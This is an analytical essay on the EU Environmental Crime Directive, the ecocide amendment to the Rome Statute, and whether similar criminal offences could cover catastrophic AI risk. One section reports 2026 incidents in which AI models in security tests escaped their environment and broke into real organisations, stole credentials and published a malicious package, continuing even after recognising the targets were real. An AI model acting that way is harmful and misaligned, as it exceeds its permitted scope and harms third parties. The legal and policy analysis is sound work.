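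In 2019, Vanuatu first suggested adding ecocide to the Rome Statute, according to the article *Ecocide*, and it made a formal proposal with Fiji and Samoa in September 2024. The proposed text, printed in the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024), uses the panel definition, so it would cover serious risks and some lawful conduct.

Under Article 121 of the Rome Statute, any state party can propose an amendment. After at least three months, the Assembly decides by a simple majority of those voting whether to take it up. If the states cannot reach consensus on the text, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of all states parties. There were 125 states parties in mid-2025, so adoption would require 84 votes, and an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against.

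Each state then decides whether to ratify. Because the proposal changes Article 5, which lists the Court's crimes, it would take effect only for the states that accept it, one year after each does so. The Court could not prosecute ecocide committed on the territory of a member that had not accepted the amendment, or by that member's nationals. If Fiji ratified and Australia did not, for example, the Court could not try an Australian executive who illegally destroyed a reef in Fiji.

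The exception protects only nationals of the ICC's members. Read literally, it would let the court prosecute an American executive in a case where it could not prosecute an Australian, because the United States is not a member. When the members added new weapons offences in 2010, they recorded an understanding that non-members would have the same protection, and they might well do the same for ecocide.

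States have been slow to ratify past amendments to the Rome Statute. By November 2024, according to the Assembly of States Parties, 46 states had ratified the 2010 amendments on the crime of aggression, and only 18 had ratified a 2019 amendment on the starvation of civilians in civil wars. Few governments would openly defend starving civilians, so ratifications seem to stall from lack of attention as well as from opposition.

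By mid-2025, 49 of the ICC's 125 members had accepted the amendment on aggression, according to the American Society of International Law, and the Court had never investigated that crime. If ecocide followed the same path, fewer than half of the members would have accepted it 15 years after its adoption. Five states, including Germany and Vanuatu, proposed widening the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, but the members did not agree, and the Assembly of States Parties postponed the question to a special session in 2029.

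The Assembly's twenty-fifth session opened on 30 November 2026. The Trust Fund for Victims' *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) lists the resolutions for the last day, 7 December. Vanuatu co-hosted a side event on environmental harm, but a side event cannot amend the Statute. In November, Mehta's *Criminalising Catastrophe* (2026) still described the addition of ecocide as a proposal.

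The Court has more urgent problems. According to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026), the members moved the meeting from New York to The Hague because of US sanctions on Court officials and visa restrictions on some participants. Jimenez Martinez's *Governing Under Siege* (2026) points out that the Court's President is among those sanctioned. PGA, a network of parliamentarians, reports in its *Rome Statute Campaign Update* (2025) that Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger have announced plans to leave. Governments trying to keep the ICC running have reason to postpone a new crime that would bring it complex scientific cases and powerful corporate opponents.

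Adding ecocide to the Rome Statute would not make companies liable, because the Statute covers only natural persons. If an oil company's directors knowingly approved a project that was likely to devastate a coast, the Court could imprison the directors, but it could not fine the company or order it to restore the coast. The Directive is stronger in this respect because it requires member states to ensure that companies can be held liable.

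Mehta discusses another global route, a treaty on crimes against humanity that the UN is preparing and that the International Union for Conservation of Nature wants to cover "environmental destruction". Like the Directive, the treaty would oblige states to prosecute the crime themselves, so it would not depend on the ICC's limited resources. But a crime against humanity must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and a company that destroys the life in a remote lake to save money would probably not meet that requirement.

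### Foreign polluters under Article 12

Article 12 of the Directive determines which cross-border cases a member state's courts must be able to hear. It also lists further grounds for jurisdiction that a state may adopt if it informs the Commission.

| Jurisdiction is mandatory if | Jurisdiction is optional if |
|---|---|
| The offence took place wholly or partly on the state's territory | The offender habitually lives in the state |
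| The offence took place on a ship or aircraft registered there | The offence was for the benefit of a company established there |
| Damage that forms part of the offence occurred there | The victim is a national or habitual resident |
| The offender is a national | The offence created a severe risk to the environment there |

The rule basing jurisdiction on where damage occurs suits qualified offences particularly well, because catastrophic damage is always one of their elements. If the Oder suffered another disaster and prosecutors could prove a qualified offence, Poland, where the discharges took place, and Germany, where some of the damage occurred, would both need to have jurisdiction. The ICC amendment might be weaker here. Vanuatu's definition of ecocide requires only a risk of damage, so a defendant could argue that no part of the crime took place where the damage occurred.

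Suppose a chemical plant in Serbia, outside the EU, releases a toxin into the Danube and destroys a protected wetland in Romania. Romania must have jurisdiction because the destruction happened there. If emergency crews stopped the toxin at the border, Romania could act against the Serbian manager only if it had adopted the optional ground for severe risks.

Even if Romania has jurisdiction, the release must still be unlawful in the Directive's sense for the manager's conduct to be a crime. The EU's rules on industrial plants generally apply only to plants in the EU, so a release that broke only the terms of a Serbian permit may not meet that definition. To convict, Romania would probably need an offence that does not depend on EU law. The Directive allows such an offence but does not require it. Belgium's ecocide offence is partly independent of EU law in this way for conduct abroad.

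Some EU rules, such as those on waste exports and pollution from ships, cover conduct outside the Union. If a foreign tanker illegally discharges oil on the high seas and ruins a stretch of Spanish coast, Spain is in a better position than Romania is against the Serbian plant. But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea normally limits the penalties for pollution by foreign ships outside territorial waters to fines, so the captain would not normally face the Directive's eight-year prison term.

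The optional ground on benefits to companies addresses a different concern, that European companies may pollute through operations elsewhere. Suppose a French group owns a mine in West Africa, and a local manager dumps toxic waste to cut costs. France must have jurisdiction if the manager is French, or if part of the offence took place in France, perhaps because executives in Paris ordered the dumping. Otherwise, French courts can hear the case only if France has adopted the optional ground and the offence was committed for the benefit of a company established there.

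The group could argue that only its African subsidiary benefited. To hold the parent company liable, the prosecutor would also have to link the offence to someone in a leading position there, as Article 6 requires. Unlawfulness is again a problem, because EU pollution limits do not normally apply to an African mine. The optional ground therefore covers far fewer cases than its wording suggests, unless a state also creates an offence that covers breaches of foreign or international law.

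Under Article 12(3), a state whose jurisdiction is based on where the damage occurred or on the offender's nationality may not require a complaint from the country where the offence took place before it prosecutes. This matters if that country's government approved the project or owns part of it. But Article 12 does not expressly stop states from requiring that the conduct also be a crime in that country. WWF found this requirement in five of the ten states it reviewed.

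### Extradition and evidence

A court with jurisdiction still needs a defendant and proof. Within the EU, a European arrest warrant can bring the defendant from another member state. If the offence is an environmental crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years in the state that issues the warrant, the other state hands over the suspect without checking whether the conduct is also a crime under its own law.

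On 29 May 2026, Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors coordinate cross-border cases, published guidance for practitioners titled *Note on Directive (EU) 2024/1203*. According to the legal journal eucrim, the agency expects the Directive's higher penalties to help cases reach the thresholds for cross-border cooperation. The higher penalties are most likely to help with wildlife crime, for which several states had low maximum sentences. They will make less difference to catastrophic pollution, which Belgium, France, Germany and Italy already punished more heavily than the Directive requires.

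If several member states can prosecute, they must cooperate to decide which one will and, where appropriate, refer the matter to Eurojust. Eurojust can recommend a state but cannot impose its choice. The decision could greatly affect the penalty, since one state may cap company fines at a fixed sum while another uses a percentage of turnover. A final judgment in one state normally prevents a second trial in another.

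Eurojust expects the Directive to have "direct positive implications" for judicial cooperation. eucrim reports that Eurojust also warned that environmental investigations are complex, expensive and dependent on specialised scientific knowledge. Better rules on jurisdiction do not give prosecutors that scientific expertise.

When suspects or evidence are outside the EU, prosecutors depend on treaties and goodwill. Many countries refuse to extradite their own nationals, and most will extradite someone only for conduct that is a crime in both states. In the Danube example, Romanian investigators could measure the toxin on their own side of the border, but they would need Serbian help to find out which tank it came from, who opened the valve and what that person knew about the wetland.

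The Council of Europe convention could add most here. If Serbia and Romania both joined, Serbia would have to criminalise the same kinds of conduct. States that need a treaty to extradite a suspect or share evidence could use the convention. If Serbia refused to extradite a suspect because of their nationality, it would at least have to establish jurisdiction to try that person itself.

Courts can collect a fine from a company's property or bank accounts in the EU, even though they cannot extradite the company. A foreign company with a large European business therefore has much more to lose than one that sells nothing there.

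The ICC has no police force either, and relies on its members to arrest suspects. The Assembly of States Parties noted that in July 2025 the Court's judges found that Hungary, an EU country that was then also a member of the Court, had failed to meet its obligations in the Palestine investigation. Prosecutions for an international crime of ecocide would face the same difficulty whenever a suspect had allies in government.

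### Does regional law help or hinder a global crime?

Campaigners see regional laws as a step towards an international crime of ecocide. They argue that once governments have a crime of catastrophic environmental damage at home, they have less reason to fear one at the ICC, and their courts will have worked out what terms such as "long-term" mean. The chief executive of Stop Ecocide International told The Brussels Times, in *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, that the international effort had moved "at rocket speed".

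The Directive has clearly influenced another regional law. Little more than a year after the EU adopted it, the Council of Europe's convention cited it in the preamble and repeated most of Article 3(3). Its effect on support for an international crime is much harder to show, because many of the main events came first. Vanuatu raised ecocide at the ICC two years before the Commission proposed the Directive, and France and Belgium had adopted ecocide laws before the EU signed it. The international campaign and national laws, both of which Recital 21 mentions, seem mainly to have influenced the EU rather than the other way around.

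Later developments fit the stepping-stone argument better. Belgium's law took effect on 1 September 2026, and two weeks later Croatia's government sent its parliament a bill that includes ecocide, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. Croatia is the more useful example because it still had to transpose the Directive. The campaign's tracker also lists a new law in Mauritius and bills in Mexico and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These countries are not bound by EU law, and Vanuatu or local campaigners may have influenced them more than the Directive did. The tracker also lists only successes, so it cannot show how many governments considered the idea and dropped it.

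The best test of whether the Directive has changed EU governments' minds about an international crime of ecocide is what they do at the ICC. The 25 states that the Directive binds could have supplied almost a third of the 84 votes needed in 2025. *Filling the Gap* reports that several European governments have signalled interest, but *Ecocide Question* (Killean, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) names only the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a later supporter of the three Pacific states' proposal. If the Directive had already changed minds, at least one EU government would probably have co-sponsored it.

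One rival argument is that regional law lowers the standard by giving cautious governments a weaker text to copy. The convention is some evidence for this, because its drafters kept the Directive's strict damage test but dropped several of its other requirements. But Vanuatu kept the panel's broader definition in the proposal it submitted five months after the EU signed the Directive. Belgium also chose a maximum sentence far above the EU's later minimum.

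A weaker text may also be needed to reach agreement. Governments in Europe have twice accepted the narrower wording, while Killean and colleagues question whether Vanuatu's definition is too broad and vague, and whether it suits a court that has historically focused on harm to people. A compromise at the ICC might therefore resemble Article 3(3), and campaigners would have to decide whether that was worth having.

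Others fear that tough European laws will push pollution abroad. This concern is reasonable for environmental regulation in general but weaker for qualified offences, because Article 3(3) only raises penalties and so gives companies that obey the law no new reason to move. A company that expects to break the law might relocate, although the Directive's offences on waste shipments, ship recycling and deforestation products cover some ways of exporting the harm. There is no evidence either way yet, because most states have not finished transposing the Directive. Researchers could test for this effect by comparing waste exports and factory closures in states that transposed it early and late.

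An ICC amendment would not remove the incentive to relocate, since a company could move its operations to a country that had not accepted the amendment, where the Court would have no jurisdiction over ecocide. Only near-universal ratification would prevent this, and no amendment to the Court's list of crimes has come close to that level of support.

The third worry is that governments will treat the Directive as a reason to do nothing more. The evidence from Germany is mixed. Two opposition parties used the debate on transposition to demand a crime of ecocide, but the government's bill contains none. If governments leave ecocide to international law, as Petzsche and Bohn would, while the ICC's members wait for a better moment, governments can cite each level as a reason for delay at the other.

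## Could the model carry offences for AI risk?

Nobody appears to have proposed copying the Directive's qualified offence for artificial intelligence. The EU already has binding safety rules for the most capable AI models, so legislators could attach criminal offences to breaches of those rules, much as the Directive does for breaches of environmental law.

### Duties and fines under the AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation of June 2024, so it applies directly to companies. Its strictest rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, cover those that pose "systemic risk". This is the risk, specific to the most capable models, of significantly affecting the EU market through their reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than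 10^25 computing operations.

Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are administrative powers, and the Act does not make any of these breaches a crime.

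The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. It did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

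### Article 83(2) as a legal basis

Article 83(2), the treaty power behind the Directive, applies only where the EU has already harmonised the policy area. The AI Act meets this condition, since its full title refers to "harmonised rules on artificial intelligence". But offences based on the Act would share its gaps. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a company that kept a dangerous model for its own use might not break any rule.

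The second condition, that common criminal rules are essential to making the policy effective, is harder to meet. When the EU proposed the Environmental Crime Directive, it had a decade of evidence that existing penalties were not working. By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months, so nobody could yet know whether fines would be enough.

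Supporters of AI offences could point to the EU's market abuse law. In April 2014, the EU adopted a new regulation on insider dealing and market manipulation together with a criminal law directive, without waiting to see whether the regulation would fail. However, it already had evidence that national penalties under a 2003 directive were weak. Supporters could also argue that waiting for evidence of failure makes less sense when one failure could be catastrophic. That is a good policy argument, but it does not show that criminal penalties would work where fines had not.

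If both conditions were met, the EU could adopt a directive by the same procedure as the Environmental Crime Directive. National prosecutors would then enforce it, whereas the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Prosecutors and the Commission would need to share evidence and coordinate penalties, because the EU rule against double jeopardy can apply to heavy administrative fines. Fining a company would not prevent the prosecution of its executives, who are legally separate from it.

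For hacking, the EU could instead use Article 83(1), whose list of serious crimes includes computer crime. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems already relies on that article. Legislators would not have to show that the AI Act's fines had failed, but the article would not cover, for example, a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

The political conditions for creating AI offences look poor. The EU spent the first half of 2026 simplifying its AI law, and the Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The EU also never adopted an earlier proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI (Tran, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, 2026).

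### A missing safeguard and a blackout

If the EU enacted a two-tier AI offence based on the Directive, the underlying offence could be an intentional breach of Article 55 of the AI Act. The offence would be qualified if the breach caused mass harm.

An American developer is about to release a model in the EU. Its testers find that the model can take over the control systems of power grids, and the company's safety plan requires a monitor to block such attacks. The head of product reads the results, learns that installing the monitor would delay the launch by two months, and orders the release without it. Criminals then use the model to cut power across parts of Poland, Germany and Czechia for a week, and 400 people die.

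**Breach.** The AI Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This avoids the problem of the Serbian chemical plant, whose discharge into the Danube might not breach any EU rule. The prosecutor would still have to show that the missing monitor breached Article 55, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not say how. The safety plan is good evidence, but a company does not necessarily break the law by departing from its own plan. The case would be much easier if the Commission had ordered the developer to install the monitor.

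Article 3(3) of the Directive could not be used to define the damage, because it covers only environmental damage. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a death and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but a single death is too low a threshold for an offence of catastrophic harm. Legislators could use figures instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that a bill proposed by the AI company Anthropic would apply where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. The blackout clearly exceeds 50 deaths. A fixed number is easier to apply than "widespread", though it would treat 49 deaths differently from 50.

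**Causation.** The developer would argue that the criminals caused the blackout. Some legal systems treat a third party's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, so the statute would need to cover a developer whose breach made the crime possible. This problem rarely arises under the Directive, because a toxin causes damage without a second offender's involvement.

**Intent.** The head of product did not want anyone to die, so for a qualified offence the prosecutor would have to prove conditional intent, meaning that the head of product recognised that mass harm was likely and accepted it. The test results help to prove knowledge. But if the head of product sincerely believed that nobody would use the model this way, a German court would find only negligence.

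Under rules like those in Article 6 of the Directive, the company would be liable because the head of product holds a leading position and acted for the company's benefit. If its worldwide turnover were €40 billion, the maximum administrative fine under the AI Act would be €1.2 billion. A criminal maximum of 5% of turnover would be €2 billion, but a member state that chose the Directive's fixed sum could set the maximum at €40 million, one-thirtieth of the administrative fine. The fixed sum would be lower than the administrative maximum for any company with a turnover above about €1.3 billion, so an AI directive should not copy that option.

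Under a rule like Article 12 of the Directive, all three countries would have jurisdiction because the deaths are part of the offence. Arresting the head of product would be harder. The United States would probably refuse extradition because American law has no general offence of failing to mitigate a systemic AI risk, so prosecutors might have to rely on a more traditional crime, such as manslaughter. They could collect a fine more easily if the company had assets in the EU.

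Ireland would be an important gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have European subsidiaries in Dublin, but an EU directive on AI crimes would bind Ireland only if it chose to take part. Irish authorities could still have to surrender a suspect under a European arrest warrant. They might first check whether the conduct was a crime in Ireland, unless the offence counted as computer crime, which is exempt from that check.

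### Without harm, a breach or intent

A small change in the facts could leave the developer with only a fine, or with no liability at all.

| Change in the facts | AI Act | Offences copied from the Directive | Separate offence of creating a catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission finds out about the missing monitor before any attack | Fine | Underlying offence only | Yes, if the risk was serious enough |
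| The developer followed every rule, but criminals found an unforeseen way around the monitor | None | None | None, if it also requires a breach |
| The safety team sent the results, but no executive read them | Fine for negligence | Underlying offence, if serious negligence is enough | Only if it covers negligence |

The first change matters more for AI than for most pollution. A prosecutor can charge a company after it has ruined a lake, and the sentence may deter others from doing the same. If an AI system caused a global disaster, there might be no functioning court and no chance to learn from the case. An offence that requires the disaster to have happened is therefore least useful for the worst risks. The two-stage model suggested for ecocide, with separate offences of risking and causing a disaster, would suit AI better.

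Jurisdiction would be easier to establish here than when emergency crews stop a toxin at the Romanian border. The developer released the model in the EU, so part of the underlying offence took place there even if nobody was harmed.

The second change makes it a weakness to require a breach of existing rules. Regulators have measured chloride in rivers for decades and can set a limit in milligrams per litre, but they cannot yet write an equivalent limit for many AI capabilities. Developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after its release. The most dangerous conduct may therefore break no existing rule. An offence that covered such conduct, as the panel definition does with "wanton" acts, would be hard to reconcile with the principle that people must be able to know in advance what is criminal.

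Carelessness is probably the most common of the three situations. A large developer may run thousands of tests, and the engineer who understands a result may have no say over the release. The AI Act's fines cover negligence, but an AI offence copied from Article 3(3) would not apply the heavier penalties to negligence.

### The intrusions of 2026

In a real case, too, no human intended to cause harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported a similar incident on 21 July. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

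Each of the Claude models was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated system to find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by the contractor Irregular, connected to the internet.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs, it extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. The model's written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but the attack continued.
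- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

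Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in test runs that its first scan had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company initially described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour departs from what the company intended. But it later concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real, and had shown "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. It found no attempt to conceal the attacks, and it commissioned an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

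In criminal law, recklessness is the fault of a person, and a court cannot convict a model, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at Anthropic or Irregular had the necessary fault. Neither company had asked the models to attack real organisations, and both were unaware of the open connection until the review in July.

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a human who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in this way would commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The difficulty is attributing an AI agent's actions to a person. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), the former Justice Department official Kiran Raj says it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies intended the intrusions. Even the Act's reckless damage offence requires the defendant to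 have gained access intentionally.

In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that after several incidents, a company whose models carry out another intrusion has acted at least knowingly. This goes too far if it means that knowing about a general risk is the same as intending a particular intrusion. The argument is also weak for the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, because they all happened before anyone had discovered any of them. But a company that ran the same tests today without checking the internet connection would find it much harder to deny serious negligence.

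European law would meet the same obstacle. The 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires intentional access. It also makes companies liable for poor supervision, as Article 6 of the Environmental Crime Directive does, but both rules apply only when a person under the company's authority has committed an offence. An AI agent is not a person, so neither rule covers inadequate supervision of one. Copying Article 6 into an AI directive would leave this gap, so legislators would need a separate offence of failing to contain or supervise an AI system.

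The harm was far from catastrophic, so a qualified offence would not have applied. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic broke the AI Act, since the tests took place before release and were the kind of adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. Under an AI law modelled on the Directive, prosecutors would have had to show a serious failure to isolate the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time could have prevented the incidents. That is evidence of a mistake, but not necessarily of a patent breach of a duty of care.

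### Who has proposed AI crimes?

The intrusions prompted US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, to introduce a bill to close the gap in hacking law. The bill would make those who develop and operate AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make operators liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. Developers of the leading models test them for this ability, so most cases against them would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable.

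This is a lower standard of fault than the Directive requires for a qualified offence, and the harm need not be catastrophic. The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

A bill that senators and members of the House unveiled on 23 September goes much further. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Individuals who violated or tried to circumvent the ban could receive up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. It had not become law by early December 2026.

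The ban would punish people for building a dangerous system, whether or not it did any harm, which deals with the problem of late punishment. Its sponsors compare the penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the ban depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Part of the definition covers a system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could plausibly apply this to models already on sale, but a defendant could argue that no current model matches humans broadly enough.

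*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) makes the academic proposal closest to a general crime of catastrophic AI harm. It argues for strict liability offences, which require no proof of fault, for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks, but would require intent for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Strict liability would solve the problem of unread warnings, but it would also punish developers who had done everything reasonable. It is easier to justify when the penalty is a fine on a company than when it is a long prison sentence.

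Congress is also considering criminal penalties for narrower harms. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2026).

Other proposals rely on regulation. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Senators were also discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring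 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which was developed largely in environmental law. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. The proposed duty would fall on governments and would not create criminal liability. Its legal basis is uncertain because lawyers disagree about the precautionary principle's exact content and status.

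### An EU directive, a treaty or an American law

| | EU directive | International treaty | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About four and a half years at the pace of the Environmental Crime Directive | Often decades to gain wide membership | Could apply soon after enactment |
| Leading developers | Reaches foreign companies that offer models in the EU | Depends on whether the United States and China join | Reaches American developers directly |
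| State-run projects | Probably excluded | Could cover officials | Depends on the statute |
| Relocation | A developer could avoid the EU market | Developers could move to states outside the treaty | Developers could move abroad |
| Enforcement | Fines are easier than arrests | Depends on cooperation between states | Prosecutors can reach executives, staff and data centres |

The definitions in an AI crime directive could be badly out of date by the time member states had to apply it. Article 83(2) allows only directives, which member states must transpose into national law. If the Commission proposed one in January 2027 and it moved as slowly as the Environmental Crime Directive, they would have to apply it from about June 2031. The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI rules took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, but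 they changed a regulation that already applied directly to companies.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is the best example of a regional criminal law treaty that spread beyond its region. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in 2001, and it took effect in 2004. The convention requires its parties to criminalise hacking and other computer offences, and to help one another secure electronic evidence. Canada, Japan and the United States took part in the drafting and later joined. By 2025 the convention had about 80 parties, more than 30 of them outside the Council of Europe.

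This record supports the idea that a European text could become a wider standard. But the Budapest Convention had two advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Most governments already wanted to stop hackers, whereas many want their own companies to build more capable AI. Each new party also gave investigators access to evidence in another country, so the convention became more useful to police even though China and Russia stayed out. An AI treaty with 80 parties could still miss the most dangerous projects if the United States and China did not join, and a treaty between only those two might do more.

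Getting both the US and China to join would be difficult. Druzin and colleagues note that the Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba have intensified competition with American companies, so each government may fear that accepting limits would help the other. Still, there is some demand for an international approach. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act when the ban bill was launched. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being developed elsewhere.

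For companies based in the United States, national law has the clearest practical advantage. American prosecutors can search a developer's offices, question its engineers and arrest its executives without an extradition request. An EU offence would mostly threaten a developer's European revenue, and the developer could avoid that threat by not offering its model in the EU. A model released only in America could still harm Europeans.

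State-run projects are the hardest to control. The Directive does not cover public bodies exercising state authority, and the AI Act excludes purely military systems. An EU offence based on both would not cover a defence ministry that recklessly released an autonomous cyberweapon. A Rome Statute crime could apply to the responsible officials personally, since official status is no defence at the ICC. But neither the United States nor China is a member of the Court, and governments are unlikely to accept a new crime aimed at their own weapons programmes.

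### Vagueness, research and late punishment

Critics of an AI crime could say that its central terms would be too vague. "Systemic risk" is harder to measure than an oil slick, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. This is a serious objection to making every breach of Article 55 a crime, but a narrower underlying offence would avoid much of it. Legislators could start with developers that knowingly disobey a written Commission order to withdraw a model or install a safeguard, or that lie to the Commission about test results. An executive who receives such an order knows what the law requires. However, the offence would depend on regulators spotting the danger first.

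Criminal law might also discourage safety research. Testers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to find out accurately what it can do. If executives feared prosecution whenever a test went wrong, they might run fewer tests. A statute could protect tests that follow specified precautions, such as isolated networks and live monitoring. Hacking law has a partial precedent. Johnson reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, helped develop policies that moved the department away from prosecuting good-faith security research.

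The risk to disclosure is at least as serious. Anthropic looked for intrusions that two of the affected organisations had not noticed, and published what it found. At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said that reports on the OpenAI incident would read like an indictment with a confession if the words "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A company that expected prosecutors to treat its reports as confessions would have less reason to write them.

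Mandatory reporting would help, and the AI Act already requires it for serious incidents involving the most capable models. But a company has to investigate before it knows whether it has anything to report, and a careless one might prefer not to investigate. Legislators could reduce penalties for companies that disclose incidents promptly, and make deliberate concealment a separate offence. Article 9 of the Directive is a model for the reduced penalties, which lets courts count it as a mitigating circumstance if an offender gives the authorities information that they could not otherwise have obtained.

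An offence of knowingly creating a serious risk would answer the objection that punishment comes too late, if prosecutors could prove how large the risk was. For the most extreme risks, the evidence may consist of a few test results and conflicting expert opinions, which would rarely prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator can order a developer to delay a release on much weaker evidence than a criminal court needs to imprison the developer's chief executive.
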